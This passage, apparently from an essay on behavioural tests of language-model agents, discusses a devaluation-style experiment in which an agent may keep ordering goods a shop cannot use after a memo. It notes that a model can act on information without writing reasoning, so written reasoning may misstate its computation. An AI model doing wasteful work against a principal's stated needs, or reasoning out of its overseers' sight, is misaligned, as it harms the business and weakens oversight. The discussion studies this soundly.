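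A language model might also take the memo into account without writing any reasoning, and then switch to B at every price. That would be good for its users, but the price of written reasoning would then be the wrong measure of how much computation the model uses to think. If a model fails the test the way a rat does, the result is harder to interpret, because the model's training text probably included descriptions of devaluation experiments. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking other models to predict the outcome beforehand. If they predict it correctly, the agent may only be reproducing what it has read. Its behavior would then be weak evidence about how habits work in animals or people, although it would still have ordered goods that the shop can't use.
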